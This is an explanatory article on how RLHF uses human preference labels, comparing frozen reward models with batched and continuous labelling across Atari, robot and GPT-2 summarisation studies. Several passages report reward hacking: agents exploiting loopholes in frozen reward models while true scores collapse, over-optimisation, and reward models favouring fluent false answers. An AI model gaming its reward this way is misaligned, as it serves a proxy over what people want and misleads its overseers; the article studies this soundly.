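# How frozen reward models and annotation batches change the use of human data in language-model training

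## How human judgments become a training signal, and when they can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of what it writes. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those picks, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that chooses actions, which here are pieces of text.

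The method suits tasks such as summarising a post or giving advice, where people can recognise quality but nobody can write a formula for it. Comparing answers is also much easier than writing them, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core reason why this kind of data works so well.

Human labels cost money and take time to collect, while reinforcement learning uses millions of outputs. Developers therefore have to decide when human judgments enter training. They can collect comparisons beforehand, fit the reward model once and freeze it, so that its parameters do not change while the policy trains, or they can refit it on new labels as the policy changes, either in rounds or almost continuously.

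### From two summaries to a reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, and their paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, includes some of the comparisons shown to their labellers. In one post, a vet assistant complains that the local fleas survive all the usual treatments. Only a drug called Comfortis has worked, but the writer has read of severe reactions in dogs and wants to hear from other owners. A trained policy wrote two summaries of the post. According to Summary A, fleas are becoming resistant to most products, including Comfortis, and the writer wants something lasting and harmless. According to Summary B, nothing has worked, Comfortis is no long-term solution, and the writer wants to hear about flea control or about the drug.

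Neither is quite right, since both leave out the fact that Comfortis works, but the labeller still has to pick one. If the labeller picks B, the resulting comparison records only that they preferred B to A. As Lambert points out, the winning answer in such data need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown.

The next step is to fit the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model and added a final layer that outputs a single number. Given the post and a summary, the network returns a score, r. To connect scores with human choices, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

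P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A)))

Say the reward model gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.7. The difference is 0.5, and the formula turns it into a probability of 0.62 that a person prefers B. The loss, the quantity that fitting tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice the labeller actually made:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

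The labeller chose B, which the reward model had given a probability of 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.48. If the labeller had chosen A, the loss would have been −log 0.38, or about 0.97. Each fitting step pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's, and the push is proportional to the probability the reward model had given the other answer. The scores therefore change little when the model was already confident in the answer the labeller chose.

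The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. Developers therefore have to set the zero point themselves, and Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written reference summaries to zero. The formula also works for more than two answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four answers, and took the probability of picking a given answer to be exp(r) for that answer divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four.

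The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more probable. Both papers use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for this. The process then repeats with another post. No person reads these summaries, and the posts need no labels. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million such episodes with a reward model trained on at most 60,000 human labels, so the model scored more than thirty outputs for each label.

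### The penalty for moving away

The policy does not train on the bare score. Both OpenAI papers subtract a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy in training, ρ the model it started from, and β a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. If both models are equally likely to produce y, the logarithm is zero and the score is unchanged. If the policy is much more likely to produce y than the starting model, the reward shrinks. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

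Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs, and their larger policy ended 14 nats from its starting point. The average penalty was thus 0.7 points of reward, more than the gap between the two flea summaries in the example. A distance of 14 nats corresponds to an output about 1.2 million times as probable as before, which is a factor of about 1.4 per token (a word or piece of a word) in a forty-token summary.

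The KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned, and it discourages the policy from settling on one stock answer. In some tasks it also keeps the text coherent and on topic. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it for this when they asked labellers to reward happy continuations of a story. Without the penalty, the policy wrote strings like "easily easily easily". The penalty's coefficient has no standard value. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set theirs to 0.001 at Anthropic and suspected that they could have done without the penalty.

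A little algebra shows how much weight the reward model carries even with the penalty in place. The policy that maximises the average of R has a known form:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β at 0.05, a score difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds of B over A by exp(10), or about 22,000. A preference that people would express 62% of the time becomes a policy that writes B and almost never A. A half-point mistake in the reward model would change the odds by the same factor. Real runs stop short of this optimum (Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap after two million episodes), but training pushes the policy toward it.

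### When outputs are sampled, labelled and used for refitting

Three events in this procedure happen at different times: the policy samples outputs, people label outputs, and developers refit the reward model. Accounts of RLHF often don't distinguish between them.

A policy trained against a frozen reward model samples new outputs throughout training, but the human labels are old. For example, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), describes a baseline method in which all the preference labels concern outputs of the starting model. During policy training, the current policy generates a new pair of responses to each prompt, and the frozen reward model scores them.

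The timing of sampling matters a good deal, even without new human labels. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that generates training responses receives the latest weights from the model in training. A frozen, off-the-shelf reward model did all the scoring. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions with GPT-4 as judge, the trained model's win rate was 53% when the generator never received new weights, 82% when it received them every ten steps, and 83% when it received them every step.

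To address distribution shift, developers can also refit a reward model using only the labels they already have.

### Distribution shift

Developers fit the reward model on outputs from one policy, then use it to score outputs from a policy that starts out identical and diverges during training. The scores are most reliable on text that resembles the labelled text. Bai and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities of their helpfulness reward models closely matched people's actual choices, but they claimed this only for outputs like those in the training data. On other text, the same family of models could be badly wrong. In one test, the researchers wrote two answers to a question about US presidential elections, one admitting ignorance and the other fluently giving false details about the electoral system. The reward models scored the false answer much higher. Bai and colleagues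 suggest this may be because the training data contained only text written by models.

Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it searches for high-scoring outputs, whether or not people would prefer them. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher reward-model score still means an output people prefer. The score keeps rising while human opinion of the outputs stalls or falls. Later experiments with simulated labellers traced this curve in detail. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already described agents that learned to exploit frozen reward models, and noted that without new feedback nobody can close a loophole the agent has found.

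*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that a larger first batch of labels generally would not keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes. The argument assumes that a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, which is a safe assumption. Fitting therefore finds the best approximation for the outputs in the data. With unlimited labels on the starting model's outputs, the result is the best approximation for the starting model. A different approximation may be best for the current policy, and in that case more labels on the starting model's outputs would never produce it.

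Their remedy refits the reward model during policy training without new labels or new samples. Each old comparison gets a weight:

w = [π(chosen) π(rejected)] / [ρ(chosen) ρ(rejected)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write Summary B and half as likely to write Summary A, the comparison between them gets a weight of 1.5. Comparisons between answers the policy has become much less likely to write get little weight. Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too much computing, so Ackermann and colleagues refit it at intervals. Their summarisation and chatbot policies were better than those standard PPO produced from the same labels. However, large weights make the fit noisy, and reweighting can only emphasise judgments that people have already made. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead feeds the policy's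 internal activations into the reward model and updates the reward model as the policy trains.

Collecting new labels on the current policy's outputs addresses the problem more directly, but it creates a feedback loop in which the reward model shapes the policy and the policy determines what people label. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that errors can build up in this loop and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied alternatives. For example, if all the summaries being compared have the same fault, comparing them won't reveal it.

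### Three schedules and their conflicting names

In single-batch collection, people label outputs of the starting model before policy training begins, and developers collect no more labels after that. In batched collection, each round starts with people labeling a batch of outputs. Developers then fit the reward model to the labels and freeze it, the policy trains against it, and the new policy generates the outputs for the next batch. In continuous collection, people label the current policy's outputs while it trains, and developers update the reward model as the labels arrive.

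The difference between batched and continuous collection is a matter of degree. In their continuous runs, Ziegler and colleagues fitted the reward model twenty times over two million episodes, so it stayed fixed for about 100,000 episodes at a time on average. The continuous method of Asghari and colleagues updates the reward model after every 64 choices. In both methods, unlike in batched collection, labelling and policy training run at the same time.

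Researchers use different terms for these schedules of collecting human labels. Ziegler and colleagues used "offline" for a single batch, "online" for continuous collection and "batched" for the rounds in between. A year later Stiennon and colleagues, six of whom had worked on the earlier paper, alternated large labelling batches with retraining and called that "the offline setting". Bai and colleagues ran a similar cycle roughly once a week and called it "iterated online RLHF", noting that their use of "online" was unconventional because they trained a new model each time. Asghari and colleagues call such a cycle "periodic" and keep "online" for continuous updates. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) call it "iterated" in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

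Papers also disagree on whether training with a single batch of human labels is online or offline. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies training as offline whenever it collects no further human labels, so it counts PPO with a fixed reward model as offline. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) treats the reward model's scores as live feedback and classifies the same procedure as online, though it acknowledges that the field has no unified definition.

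Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that online methods generally beat offline ones at the same KL divergence. Their main offline method, a variant of direct preference optimisation, trained the policy on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. Its online counterpart sampled from the current policy, but the model that judged those samples had learned from the same fixed comparisons. The finding is therefore evidence that fresh samples help, but it doesn't show whether fresh human labels would.

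### What the proxy buys and what freezing adds

A learned reward model can quickly score millions of outputs, more than any budget would let people read. Developers get this advantage whether they freeze the model or keep refitting it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that a separate reward model lets the policy learn from episodes nobody has labelled, and that developers can test the reward model by itself.

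Freezing the reward model separates the labelling work from the training work. The policy trains against the same network that developers tested until the round ends, and developers have time to find bad labels before fitting anything to them. Freezing also suits the way companies buy labels. According to Lambert, vendors deliver preference data in weekly batches, and a typical contract runs for about six weeks. The first weeks are spent mostly on calibration, and buyers should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. In a continuous system, some of those labels would already have influenced the policy.

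## Atari games and simulated robots, 2017: a learned reward replaces most human queries

The OpenAI work on language models grew out of a project that collected labels continuously. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. The agents learned what to do only from people's comparisons of short video clips. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score and hid the signal that a game had ended, because either could have revealed the task.

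In some earlier systems, the agent learned directly from a person's feedback, and only during episodes in which the person gave it. That was impractical for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so Christiano and colleagues used a learned reward in place of the person's feedback most of the time.

### Acting, comparing and refitting at the same time

The method runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy plays, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward. In the second, people choose the better of two clips from that play, call a tie or say that they can't tell. The third keeps refitting the reward model (the paper calls it a reward predictor) to the comparisons collected so far and sends the new parameters to the policy's training process.

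Each clip lasts between one and two seconds. An Atari clip has 25 time steps, and the reward model scores each step separately. The sum of these scores is the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a single judgment helps set the reward for every time step in both clips. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other.

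The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each fitted to a different random resample of the comparisons, and the policy trained on their average output. To choose comparisons for people to judge, the software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and selected those for which the networks' predictions differed most. On some tasks this method worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

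People labelled fastest at the beginning. A quarter of all comparisons on the robot tasks, and the first 500 on Atari, used clips of an untrained policy acting at random. After that, the Atari labelling rate fell roughly in proportion to 5 million / (T + 5 million), where T is the number of frames played, so it had halved after five million frames. The early labels gave the policy a usable reward to start from, and the later ones let the reward model adapt as the agent reached new situations. The Atari reward models were trained on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels had enough weight.

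This arrangement tied the training runs to people's working hours. Contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet and labelled at uneven rates, which may have concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. In the run for Hopper, a one-legged robot, progress was irregular because one contractor did not keep to the schedule.

### What the learned reward saved

With 700 human comparisons per task, the robot agents came close to agents trained on the true reward. Results in Atari were more mixed, with 5,500 comparisons per game. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score, because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues also used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach the simulated robot Hopper to do backflips, a behaviour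 for which they had no reward formula.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. On Atari, they made 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips, covering 275,000 of 50 million time steps, or 0.55%. Christiano and colleagues estimate that the learned reward cut the need for human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude, but the size of the reduction depends on what counts as one judgment. Comparing all 50 million steps in pairs of clips would have taken a million comparisons, about 180 times as many as people made. Judging every step separately would have taken 50 million judgments, about 9,000 times as many.

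Christiano and colleagues also estimated the costs. Training an Atari agent took a day on a machine that rented for about $700 a month, so the computing cost about $25. Labelling 5,000 pairs took around five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Since labels and computing already cost about the same, they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further. At the same speed and wage, a million comparisons would take 1,000 hours and cost $7,250, or 290 times as much as the computing.

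The method achieved these savings without freezing the reward model. Because the reward kept changing, only algorithms that could handle such changes were suitable.

### The same arithmetic for a language model

In the 2020 summarisation project, people made 64,832 comparisons in total, while one policy trained for a million episodes, each a single summary. One comparison per episode would have required about 15 times as many comparisons for that run alone, or half that if the new summaries were compared with each other in pairs.

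However, one judgment per summary would be a noisy reward. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. A single labeller also agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. With three judgments per summary, the run would have needed 46 times as many labels as the project collected, and collecting those had already taken thousands of hours. A reward model reduces the noise with fewer labels because it learns from all the comparisons together.

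Developers can also reuse a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies against the same one, each with a different KL penalty. They could also try at least seven learning rates and several random seeds for the reward model without collecting new labels. If people supplied the reward directly, each new policy run would need its own judgments, since each policy writes different text. Searching for good training settings, or repeating a run to see whether its result was luck, would then take many more judgments. Researchers who compare algorithms often simulate the people for this reason. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) called real human input "prohibitive" for quick evaluation, so for *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, they wrote simulated teachers that sometimes make mistakes, skip questions or give too much weight to the end of a clip.

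Waiting for human answers at each batch would also have slowed training. The larger summarisation policy trained on batches of 256 summaries, so a million episodes took about 3,900 batches. A five-minute pause at each one would have added almost two weeks. Training could have continued during the wait, but the answers would then have concerned an older version of the policy. Five minutes is also optimistic. According to Lambert, companies have to book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and even a small contract for preference data costs about $500,000.

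### Live human judges in 2026

The November textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still describes RLHF as using a model to supply the reward. No research group appears to have published a language-model experiment in which people judge the outputs at every training step.

At least one company, the Swiss start-up Rapidata, sells such a service, though. It reaches people through phone apps, where users can answer a question instead of watching an advertisement. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jason Corkill, said that a few clients' systems now request human judgments during training, according to VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*. The article doesn't identify those clients or give any results.

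Rapidata's product page *Online RLHF* gives an example in which a model makes eight images for one prompt, people compare them in pairs, and software turns the votes into a ranking within seconds. Another page, *Replace the reward model with real humans*, advertises a capacity of about 6,000 judgments a minute. At that rate, people could make a million judgments in under three hours, so the number of judgments needed may no longer, by itself, rule out having people supply the reward during training. But the example ranking used 312 votes for its eight images. Ranking a million outputs that thoroughly would take 39 million votes, or four and a half days of the entire advertised capacity.

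The examples ask which image looks better, which people can answer at a glance, whereas they have to read a post before they can judge a summary of it. The sample code also sets a limit of 300 seconds, after which the software returns whatever votes have come in. Rapidata offers the votes both for training a reward model and for direct use on the policy, so some of its clients may just be refitting a reward model very often.

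### When the labels stop early

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether labels had to be collected throughout training. In a condition called "no online queries", they collected all the labels in one batch, using behaviour from a starting policy that acted at random. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels. The robot results are averages of five runs with 700 labels each. The Atari results are averages of three runs with 5,000 labels each, close to the 5,500 used in the full method.

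Agents trained this way did poorly. On Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to a change in the situations the agent encounters as it learns. They don't analyse the Pong clips in detail, but a likely explanation is that a paddle moving at random usually misses the ball, so the early clips show many lost points and very few won ones. Comparing these clips can teach a reward model that losing a point is bad, but hardly anything about winning one. Suppose the true reward is −1 for a lost point, +1 for a won point and 0 the rest of the time. The reward model may learn the −1 correctly but score a won point about the same as ordinary play, and it could still be accurate on almost every clip in its training data. Under that reward, an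 agent can do no better than keep the rally going forever.

Lee and colleagues describe the same problem more generally. They say that a random policy reaches few kinds of situation and behaves incoherently, so comparing its behaviour provides little information. To address this, an algorithm called PEBBLE trains the agent to explore as many different situations as it can before anyone compares its behaviour.

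Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback in general "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". Their experiment doesn't fully support such a broad claim, because the labels stopped early and covered only clumsy play, and either could have caused the failure.

### Frozen rewards with better coverage

In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested frozen reward models that had learned from more than random play. They trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them simulated, and spread all but 500 of these over the course of training. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

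In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained alongside a changing reward model. They found loopholes in the frozen reward, and their predicted reward rose while their actual scores collapsed. When labelling continued, annotators could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models, although scores also dipped temporarily at times with continuous labels. These were also the three games they had chosen for their difficult exploration.

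The frozen reward model did not produce a significantly better agent in any of the nine games, even though one might expect a finished model to be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing.

Other experiments succeeded with a fixed set of judgments. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from recordings ranked from worst to best. For the robot tasks, they recorded an agent at successive stages of its training and ranked the recordings by true reward. They fitted a reward model to pairs of short excerpts, then trained a new agent against it without collecting more judgments. In one test with a simulated running robot, they used only the nine worst recordings. Across the robot and Atari tasks, the new agents often performed more than twice as well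 as the best recording. Although the recordings were poor, they showed an agent improving, which clips of a random policy do not.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, went further and fixed the agent's experience as well as the source of the clips. Their recordings showed a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze. The agent learned to circle the maze counter-clockwise from a small number of comparisons and no new practice in the simulator, though no recording showed a complete lap. They also found that many standard tests with fixed recordings are poor tests of a learned reward, because replacing every reward with zero or another constant often gave a policy as good as the true rewards did.

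Over-optimisation can also occur when methods learn from fixed recordings. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify it as one of two main reasons these methods need so many comparisons. The other is a poor choice of what to compare.

The 2017 conclusion is therefore too strong as a general rule. A fixed set of labels can be enough if it covers the kinds of behaviour that training later produces, but it's hard to know in advance whether it will.

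A pretrained language model is far more capable at the start of training than an Atari agent that acts at random. In the summarisation project, people preferred the output of a model trained only on example summaries to the human-written references 43% of the time. A first batch of comparisons from such a model can include both good and bad answers. The prompts also stay the same during training, whereas a game agent's moves determine which situations it meets next. The KL penalty further limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point. Still, the frozen Atari reward models had also learned from competent play, and new agents found loopholes in three of them. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared a single batch of labels with continuous labelling on language models. The single batch worked about as well for imitating a style, but worse for summarising Reddit posts.

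## Four text tasks in 2019: continuous labelling compared with one fixed batch

Ziegler and colleagues applied the 2017 method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They trained each policy for two million episodes, collecting labels continuously in some runs and in a single batch in others.

In two of the four tasks, the policy read an excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens, and labellers looked for happy text in one task and vivid description in the other. In the other two, the policy summarised either news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* or Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read", which Reddit users write before their own summaries). In the main summarisation runs, the researchers added "TL;DR:" to the end of each text and let GPT-2 continue, without first training it on example summaries.

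Freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four outputs. Showing four at a time let them judge more outputs for each long post they read. An earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but these drifted during training because labellers adjusted their standards as the policy changed.

### How the continuous system worked

The continuous system had to keep two processes in step, one run by computers and one by people. Ziegler and colleagues did this with a schedule for the number of labels that had to be in before each episode:

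l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/N_π)²)

Here n is the episode, N_π the total number of episodes, N₀ the number of labels collected before training and N the final number of labels. Halfway through training, n/N_π is 0.5, so the squared term is 0.25 and 75% of the remaining labels must have been collected. Suppose a run has two million episodes and 10,000 of its 60,000 labels arrive before training starts. The system then needs 47,500 labels by the one-millionth episode. It needs a new label every 20 episodes at the start, and this rate falls steadily to zero by the end, so more of the labels arrive early, when they can influence more of the run.

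If the labellers fell behind schedule, policy training paused. To keep them supplied with work, the system sent more requests whenever the total sent fell below l(n) + 1,000, so at least 1,000 requests were always waiting for an answer. Labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy had written the text, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019). A thousand open requests and a half-hour wait imply about 2,000 labels an hour, or 30 hours for 60,000 labels. They also imply some delay in training, because in the example above 1,000 labels cover roughly the first 20,000 episodes, and the policy keeps changing during that time.

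The researchers fitted the reward model before the first episode and refitted it 19 times, at evenly spaced label counts. Labels arrived fastest at the beginning, so the refits were also most frequent then. If the refits divided the remaining labels into twenty equal parts, the first came after about 51,000 episodes and the last after about 1.55 million. In that case, the policy would have trained against an unchanging reward model for the last 450,000 episodes, more than a fifth of the run.

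Each refit of the reward model started from the original language model with a new random final layer and made one pass through every label collected so far. The 2017 Atari reward models, by contrast, did not keep learning from the oldest labels. After each refit, the researchers rescaled the scores so that those given to the starting language model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise, a refit could have changed the size of the scores and so the relative strength of the KL penalty.

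To track progress, the system regularly showed labellers two outputs from the starting model and two from the current policy, and it also added their choices to the training data. For 5% of the queries, the researchers collected answers from five different people, which let them measure how often labellers agreed. The published label counts include these repeats, so 60,000 labels cover roughly 50,000 different queries.

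### A simulated labeller

To test the method on a task whose true reward they knew, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a program. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative, and the program always chose the continuation the classifier rated most positive. The policy was a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and they repeated each run with five random seeds.

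With 20,000 to 60,000 queries, or one for every 33 to 100 episodes, the policy did nearly as well as one that received the classifier's exact score for every output. Early in training, the policy sometimes improved faster with the learned reward than with the true one, as in some of the 2017 experiments.

The simulated labeller was perfectly consistent, unlike people, so this test couldn't show how many human labels a task would need. For the real version of the task, 5,000 human labels were enough. The two figures are based on different measures, though, because the simulation measured how close the policy came to the score it could have reached with direct access to the reward, while the human test measured whether people liked the results.

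People also preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human labels to one trained on the classifier's judgments, choosing the first policy's text for 77% of the excerpts. The classifier had learned from product reviews, and it was a poor substitute for human judgments of which fiction passage was happier.

### A tie on style

For the final evaluations, three labellers judged outputs for each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided. With 5,000 labels from a single batch, the trained policy beat the starting model on 88% of texts in the happiness task and 86% in the description task. Against a policy trained with 5,000 continuous labels, the single-batch policy won on 50% and 48%. With 1,024 texts, the random choice of texts alone can shift a result by about three points either way, so the 50% and 48% results are ties.

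The researchers adjusted the KL penalty during training to bring the policies to a set distance from the starting model, 10 nats for happiness and 6 for description. This kept either labelling schedule from doing better simply because its policy had moved further.

However, the style tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference between the schedules. A policy trained on 20,000 labels from a single batch beat the 5,000-label version only 52% of the time on one task and 53% on the other. If four times as many labels barely helped, collecting them at a different time was unlikely to help much either. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained language models learned to recognise sentiment from very few examples. Their reward model probably needed only a few labels to recognise happy text, whichever policy had written it.

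Outside researchers have reproduced part of this work. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a new implementation whose learning curves on the style tasks nearly match those of the original code. Some of the original data had been lost or corrupted, so both implementations ran on similar datasets instead. The released code covered only single-batch training and not the continuous system, which makes the comparison between schedules much harder to repeat.

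### A win for continuous labels on summaries

On the summarisation tasks, the researchers trained policies with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 continuous labels, and one with 60,000 labels from a single batch. The table gives the percentage of texts on which the policy with 60,000 continuous labels won.

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 labels, single batch | 64% | 65% |
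| 30,000 labels, continuous | 40% | 62% |
| 15,000 labels, continuous | 79% | 47% |
| Starting model | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on example summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Continuous labelling clearly outperformed the single batch on both datasets. For the Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues report 71% in their introduction but 64% in their results. The 64% figure is the better one to use because it comes with the full set of comparisons and the details of the evaluation. They also found that the single-batch policy's summaries were often inaccurate.

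The starting model's weakness may explain this. The researchers checked 30 of its summaries for each dataset, and only six in each set were accurate. If each of the four summaries in a query independently has a 20% chance of being accurate, 41% of queries contain no accurate summary. Labellers then have to choose among different kinds of error. A reward model fitted only to such choices has limited evidence for distinguishing good summaries from passable ones, which it must do once the policy improves. With continuous collection, labellers see better summaries as training goes on.

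The size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction. Researchers often score summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. On the news articles, the continuous policy averaged 28.7 and the single-batch policy 25.6. On Reddit they scored almost the same, 11.2 and 11.1. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the gap on news may be largely noise, because training runs vary considerably and are expensive to repeat with human labellers.

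Their other results show how large that noise could be. On news articles, the continuous policy trained with 15,000 labels had a ROUGE score of 29.6, higher than the one trained with 60,000. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with 30,000 labels to the one trained with 60,000 by 60% to 40%. Doubling the labels is unlikely to have made the policy worse. If luck in training can produce that 60–40 result, it could also account for a good part of a 64–36 result in the expected direction.

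The policies may also have moved different distances from the starting model. For summarisation, the researchers fixed the KL penalty coefficient, although they had found that runs with the same coefficient could end at quite different distances. Still, the continuous policy won by a similar margin on two datasets, and its Reddit summaries were visibly more accurate. These results are reasonable evidence that fresh labels helped, but they don't show precisely how much.

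A single batch normally leaves time for careful checking, but the researchers had Scale collect all the labels under the same demand for speed because they had expected continuous collection to be crucial. The experiment therefore compared fresh labels with older ones of similar quality, and it did not test whether a slower, better-checked batch would have closed the gap.

### What continuous labelling cost the researchers

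Despite these results, Ziegler and colleagues decided to stop labelling continuously. They had three complaints.

Labelling, reward-model fitting and policy training all ran together as one distributed system. The software was complicated, and a bug in any part broke the whole run, which slowed development.

Debugging was also awkward because the researchers could rarely change one part and test it alone. To find and fix a fault in the reward model, for instance, they would switch to training it separately on stored labels, then return to the continuous system until something else went wrong.

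The most serious problem was label quality. Scale checked its freelancers with hidden test questions. A few trusted labellers first answered queries about the starting model's outputs, and the queries on which several of them agreed became the tests. Scale mixed these into the normal work and removed people who did badly on them. But the tests contained only text from the starting model, so as the policy's outputs changed, labellers could in principle tell a test from a real query. The tests also measured how well people judged a kind of text that the policy no longer wrote.

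Speed made this worse, because by the time Scale identified a poor labeller, the reward model had often already trained on some of that person's choices. The researchers could leave those labels out of later refits, but by then the policy had trained against a reward model fitted to them. They often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had ended.

How good were the labels? For 100 queries in each of two tasks, two of the researchers made their own choices and compared them with the labellers'. Two people choosing at random among four outputs would agree 25% of the time. On the happiness task, pairs of labellers agreed 38% of the time, a researcher and a labeller 44%, and two researchers 62%. On Reddit summaries, the figures were 46%, 38% and 61%. (In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues describe the 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and labellers, but the more detailed table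 in their appendix attributes them to pairs of labellers.)

Even the researchers disagreed with each other on almost four queries in ten, so some of the noise came from the task itself. Reasonable people will differ when, for example, one summary omits an important point and the other gets a detail wrong. On the Reddit posts, though, labellers agreed with one another somewhat more often than they agreed with the researchers. The difference could be chance, since there were so few queries, or it could mean that the labellers shared a standard of their own.

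In another incident, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what people liked least. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the KL penalty, and the two errors together kept the text fluent. The labellers' instructions were to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull.

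### Summaries that copied

The summarisation policies had learned to copy. Given a Reddit post praising the musician Emma Blackery, the policy trained on 60,000 continuous labels skipped the opening sentence, about why the writer chose Reddit over a YouTube comment, and reproduced the next four, leaving out only the word "complicated". About 71% of the sentences in that policy's Reddit summaries came straight from the post, and 98% of the sentences in its news summaries came straight from the article. In human-written summaries, the figures were about 1% and 3%.

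Ziegler and colleagues called these policies "smart copiers" because they varied what they copied. On Reddit, 28% of the summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did so when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". This skill may not have come from the labels, because GPT-2 also skipped such openings before any training on human choices.

Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries contained only claims that the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on example summaries. That model paraphrased more, and often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly. The labellers' instructions mentioned inaccuracy but not copying. Since the starting model sometimes copied, and was accurate when it did, training would have made copying more frequent even if every labeller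 had followed the instructions exactly.

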